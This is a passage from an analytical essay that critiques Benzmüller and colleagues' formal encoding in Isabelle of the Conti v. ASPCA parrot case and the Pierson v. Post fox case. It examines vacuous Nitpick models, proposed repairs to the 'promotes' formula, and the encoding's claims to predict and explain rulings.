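The other dispute concerns an animal that already had an owner. Judge Martin Rodell of the Civil Court of the City of New York recounted the facts in *Conti v. ASPCA* (1974). Chester was a show parrot that the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) used in educational exhibitions for children. In June 1973 he escaped during an exhibition and settled in a tall tree. The ASPCA spent seven hours trying to retrieve him, but he was gone by the next morning.

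A week later Edward Conti saw a parrot in his backyard in Queens. He fed it three times a day for two weeks, until it entered his house and he put it in a cage. When he called the ASPCA for advice on keeping parrots, it sent two representatives, who identified the bird as Chester and took him away. Conti sued to get him back.

The judge first had to determine whether the bird was Chester. The ASPCA's witnesses testified that Chester could say "hello" and dangle by his legs, but in court "the parrot stood mute". The judge accepted the identification anyway. Conti also argued that the ASPCA had only a qualified right to the bird, which passed to whoever captured him after his escape. The judge agreed that this is the law for wild animals, and cited a case about an escaped sea lion whose original owner had lost his right to it. But he found that Chester was domesticated, "subject to training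 and discipline", and that the ASPCA was therefore entitled to keep him.

Benzmüller and colleagues encode the argument for the ASPCA. They make the ASPCA the plaintiff and Conti the defendant, although Conti was the one who sued. This doesn't affect the proof, since every premise it uses about the parties applies equally to either side.

The ASPCA's facts are that the animal is a parrot and a pet, that the ASPCA cares for it, that it is the ASPCA's property, and that Conti captured it. The ASPCA's theory connects these facts to the general knowledge by stating that capturing a domestic animal counts as appropriating it, that caring for an animal makes one responsible for its maintenance, and that having it as property makes one its owner. The ASPCA also concedes that capture gives Conti possession.

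Because pets are domestic, R3 applies and yields STABᵈ ≺ RELIᵖ ⊕ RESPᵖ. This means that the ASPCA's reliance on its ownership and its responsibility for the parrot together outweigh the stability gained by respecting Conti's possession. The rest of the proof follows Post's, with reliance and responsibility in place of efficiency and will, and ends in □≺(For p), a ruling for the ASPCA in every strictly better state. Sledgehammer's one-line proof uses R3, the links F3, F4 and F5, the animal axioms W6 and W8, and the premises about parties and betterness that Post's proof also needed. Unlike in Post's proof, the decisive rule is in this list, because R3 is part of the general knowledge.

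R3 fits the outcome better than it fits the judge's reasoning. Benzmüller and colleagues say the court held that the owner of a domestic animal keeps it as long as he has not neglected it or stopped caring for it, but the opinion of the Civil Court, City of New York contains no such test. After finding that Chester was domesticated, the judge needed only the ordinary rule that a true owner can recover lost property from a finder. Responsibility is the modellers' interpretation, and reliance is closer to what the judge wrote.

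Nitpick ran the same three checks with three states and found a model each time, including one in which the court rules for Conti. Benzmüller and colleagues print in full one of the models of the ASPCA's premises. It contains one animal and three states, none better than another.

The encoding treats the most contested legal question, whether Chester the parrot was wild or domesticated, as settled by the fact that he was a pet. Conti's side could instead have said that the parrot was free-roaming and no longer a pet, that the ASPCA pursued it and that Conti captured it. With Pierson's theory and the axiom that parrots are animals, the same eight steps that proved the ruling for Pierson would then prove a ruling for Conti.

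## Judging what the proofs show

The Isabelle proofs show that in both disputes the ruling follows from one side's premises. Nitpick can separately establish that the premises are consistent by finding a model, but the model may satisfy them in an uninteresting way. Neither tool can test whether the premises are good law, so lawyers have to judge that.

### An endless chain of better states

The published definitions have a consequence that neither the conference paper nor the preprint mentions. If any state is strictly better than the disputed one, Pierson's premises require infinitely many such states. A reader can check this in four steps:

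1. In the disputed state w, Post has pursued the fox and Pierson has captured it. So F1 applies to Post and F3 applies to Pierson.
2. Suppose that a state v is strictly better than w. Exactly one party wins in v.
3. If Post wins in v, F1 requires will for Post to hold in some state strictly better than v. If Pierson wins in v, F3 requires stability for Pierson to hold in some state strictly better than v. Either way, there is a state u strictly better than v.
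4. Betterness is transitive, so u is also strictly better than w. The argument therefore applies to u, which needs a better state above it, and so on.

The chain can't loop back, because no state is strictly better than itself. So in a finite model, no state is strictly better than w. "In every strictly better state, the court rules for Pierson" is true there only because there are no such states, and the same sentence about Post is true for the same reason.

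The argument doesn't use R2 or any other ranking. It applies whenever each party has at least one factor linked to a ruling in that party's favour, which covers Post's argument, the ASPCA's argument and any other dispute with something to balance.

Nitpick's models are finite, and its consistency checks also assume that the facts of the case hold in every state. As a result, no state in the models it finds is strictly better than any other, and the rankings hold only vacuously too. R2, which ranks stability above will, requires every state with will for Post to have a strictly better state with stability for Pierson. Since there are no strictly better states, R2 can hold only because no state has will for Post.

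The model that Benzmüller and colleagues print for the parrot case has the same feature. R3 forces stability to be absent from all three states, for both parties, although Conti's possession is supposed to promote stability. The court rules for Conti in all three states, even though this is a model of the ASPCA's premises. The checks show that the premises don't contradict each other, so the proofs don't depend on a contradiction, but they don't show that the premises can hold together in a situation where values compete.

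### Two repairs

The optional axiom that every state has a strictly better one would rule out the empty case, and Pierson's premises can satisfy it. Take states 0, 1, 2 and so on, each better than the one before, and let the facts of the case hold in all of them. Will for Post holds only in state 0. Stability for Pierson holds from state 1 onwards, and so does the ruling for Pierson. No other basic values hold. Then:

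- R2 is satisfied, because state 1 is better than state 0 and has stability for Pierson.
- F1 is satisfied, because from state 1 onwards Post never wins and will for Post never holds in a later state.
- F3 is satisfied, because from state 1 onwards Pierson always wins and stability for Pierson always holds in a later state.

The remaining rankings are satisfied because the values on their losing sides hold nowhere. This is a much better consistency result than Nitpick's, since will and stability both occur and one actually outweighs the other. With the axiom, Pierson's premises also exclude a court that rules for Post in every state, as they should.

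Nitpick can't find this model, however. Any finite ordering contains a state with nothing strictly better, so the axiom has no finite models, whatever the legal premises are. A modeller who adopted it would have to construct the endless chain by hand and prove that it satisfies the premises.

A smaller change to the "promotes" formula would avoid this for two of the three arguments. The formula currently links a ruling to a value that holds in some strictly better state. Suppose it linked the ruling to a value that holds in some state at least as good, which the preference logic writes as ◇⪯:

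F → □≺(D ↔ ◇⪯P↓)

Pierson's proof still works. If Post won in a better state v, will for Post would hold in v or in a state at least as good. By R2, stability for Pierson would hold in a still better state, so Pierson would also have to win in v. Two states are now enough for a model. Will for Post holds in the worse state, and stability for Pierson holds in the better one, where Pierson wins. The ASPCA's premises also have a two-state model of this kind.

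Post's premises require an endless chain of strictly better states, because his hunting rule covers both parties. The rule ranks Pierson's stability below Post's efficiency and will, and it also ranks Post's stability below Pierson's efficiency and will. In the encoding, stability and efficiency are the same set of basic values, so every state with the efficiency that Post needs must have a strictly better state. Restricting the rule to the party who is the hunter would solve this.

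### When only one side has a reason

If Post had stayed at home and Pierson had caught a fox that nobody was chasing, Pierson's claim to the fox should be stronger than in the actual case, but it cannot be proved in the encoding.

Two states are enough to show this. State 2 is better than state 1, the facts hold in state 1, no basic value holds in either state, and the court rules for Post in state 2. F3 requires that Pierson win in state 2 if and only if stability for Pierson holds in a still better state. He doesn't win and there is no better state, so F3 is satisfied. F1 no longer applies to Post, because he pursued nothing. All the premises hold, yet the ruling for Pierson isn't recommended.

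The eight-step proof needs Post's hunt because it gets stability for Pierson from a comparison with will for Post. Nothing else in the premises guarantees that stability for Pierson will hold in any state. Neither repair changes this, since a chain of states with no values, in which Post always wins, satisfies the premises under both repairs. A modeller could add a premise that stability for Pierson remains within reach from every better state. The ruling would then follow from F3 alone, without the ranking of stability over will.

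### Both sides at once

Together, the two sides' premises prove both rulings, but both can hold only if no state is strictly better than the disputed one. The consistency check would not reveal this clash, because a single state satisfies the joined premises if all the facts and none of the basic values hold in it. Even the dispute about whether the fox was roaming free disappears, because Post's encoded premises omit that fact rather than deny it. If the modeller also adopts the axiom that every state has a strictly better one, the joined premises become contradictory, and the provers can then derive anything from them.

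A court would ask which rule takes priority, for instance whether a special rule for hunting displaces the general one for wild animals. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that realistic modelling needs ways to handle overruling and conflicts between rules. They plan to add conditionals that allow exceptions, and they also suggest logics in which a contradiction doesn't make every statement provable.

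The conditional with exceptions that Benzmüller and Fuenmayor have already defined would not let the hunting rule override R2. It tests a rule's conclusion only in the best states where the rule's condition holds, but a ranking holds in every state of a model or in none. If someone appropriates a wild animal in any state, R2's ranking therefore holds in every state, as with the ordinary "if … then". Exceptions would need rankings that can differ from state to state. The conditional could affect the links F1 to F5, because their conclusions vary between states.

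Benzmüller and Fuenmayor listed rules with exceptions as further work in 2021, and the 2024 journal version, by Benzmüller and colleagues, still lists them. It keeps the same "promotes" formula, rules, links and both sides' premises in the fox case, so all of these results apply to it too.

### Can it predict rulings?

In the preprint, Benzmüller and colleagues write that their model allowed them to "successfully predict" case outcomes by "just using logic". Their evidence is two cases whose outcomes they already knew. They wrote R3 to express what they took to be the holding in *Conti*, and they revised the definition of "promotes" until the wild-animal cases came out satisfactorily. Agreement with those cases is useful evidence that the language can express the outcomes, but it is not a prediction. Given different premises, the same software also proves a ruling for Post, who lost. Predicting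 the result would have required choosing between the two sets of premises without knowing who won.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the court will make the recommended ruling. In the endless chain above, the court can rule for Post in state 0, the disputed state, without violating any of Pierson's premises. Predicting the ruling requires the further assumption that courts do what the values recommend.

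The two English cases that Berman and Hafner compared with *Pierson* provide a small test on other facts. In *Young v. Hitchens*, the plaintiff pursued the fish and the defendant caught them. With Pierson's theory and an added axiom that fish are animals, the eight steps lead to a ruling for the defendant, who won the actual case. But the modeller still has to choose Pierson's theory over one that protects fishermen's labour, much as Post's theory protects hunters.

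The shared file contains R4, a rule modelled on *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, but its rules don't yield the precedent's outcome from the facts of the case. Keeble wanted the ducks and owned the pond, and Hickeringill acted out of malice. All the links that apply favour Keeble. Hickeringill only frightened the ducks away, so he has no possession to rely on and no link in his favour. This is the one-sided situation again. The premises are satisfied by two states without any values, with Hickeringill winning in the better one.

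In a serious test, the researchers would fix the definitions and rules in advance, and people who didn't know the outcomes would encode the facts of new cases. The researchers would then count how often they could prove the right ruling, the wrong ruling, both or neither. The journal version suggests some candidates by relating Lomfeld's poles to the values at stake in a dispute over a stray baseball and in American cases about privacy and law enforcement, but it doesn't encode those cases.

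Benzmüller and Fuenmayor generally reply to such objections that every choice above the base logic can be revised. This works well against the complaint about empty models, since changing one operator fixes most of it, but it is a poor defence of prediction. The more a modeller may revise after seeing the outcome, the less a match with the outcome proves. Cases used in the search for a reflective equilibrium can no longer serve as tests.

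### Does it explain them?

The claim to explain rulings is better supported. A lawyer who rejects the ruling for Pierson can trace it to R2 and dispute it there, and few methods that only output a winner allow anything similar.

But a correct account of a derivation can still be a poor account of the law. The premises for Pierson's victory include F1, which is there because Post hunted the fox. A lawyer would count the hunt in Post's favour, yet without it the ruling for Pierson no longer follows in the model, which misrepresents the law on property in foxes.

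Neither the conference paper nor the preprint reports a test with lawyers outside the project. It would be useful to know whether such lawyers can read the proofs, find a planted error in the premises, and notice what the premise list omits.

Translation errors are the main risk because Isabelle can't detect them. For example, the journal version's text now says, in explaining Post's argument, that the fox was "already in (quasi) possession of the hunter", which brings the argument closer to Livingston's dissent. But the formulas still give possession to Pierson alone, and the shared file rules out both parties possessing the same animal. The English explanation and the proof's premises therefore describe different arguments, yet Isabelle still accepts the proof. Automating the translation, for instance with a language model, could save much of the work of encoding. But it would make comparing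 the English with the formulas more important, since Isabelle wouldn't detect a machine's misreading of a case either.

### Ranking or weighing

The main alternative to ranking values is to weigh them numerically. Alexy's weight formula multiplies three quantities for each principle: how seriously the decision would interfere with it, its abstract weight, and how reliable the factual assumptions are. It then divides one principle's product by the other's to determine which prevails and by how much.

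Numerical models can represent accumulation and degree, which the rankings in Isabelle handle badly. Suppose, in a simple additive model, that stability has a weight of 3 and that will and efficiency have a weight of 2 each. Together, will and efficiency have a weight of 4 and defeat stability, although neither would do so alone. In the encoding, Post's side has to assert as a separate rule that the two together outweigh stability. Degree matters because Livingston thought the case depended partly on how close the hunter was to his quarry and what kind of dogs he used. A numerical model can let the strength of Post's claim rise as the hounds close in, whereas a ranking rule needs a condition that is either met or not.

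The argument for rankings is that nobody knows where the numbers should come from. If the example gave will a weight of 1 instead of 2, the two sides would tie, and a judge cannot find the right figure in any statute or precedent. Courts give reasons of the form "certainty matters more than this hunter's effort", and an opponent can challenge such a comparison directly, which is harder to do with a number. But rankings require someone to write a rule for each comparison and each set of circumstances, and to say what happens when two rules conflict.

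Benzmüller and colleagues consider it a strength that their approach needs no weights, but they agree with Sartor that quantitative models should be "integrated with logic and argumentation". Their framework could do this, since higher-order logic can express arithmetic. A modeller could define "outweighs" by comparing sums of weights and use Isabelle to prove for which ranges of weights Pierson wins. Lawyers could then argue about whether the weights lie in that range without agreeing on exact figures.
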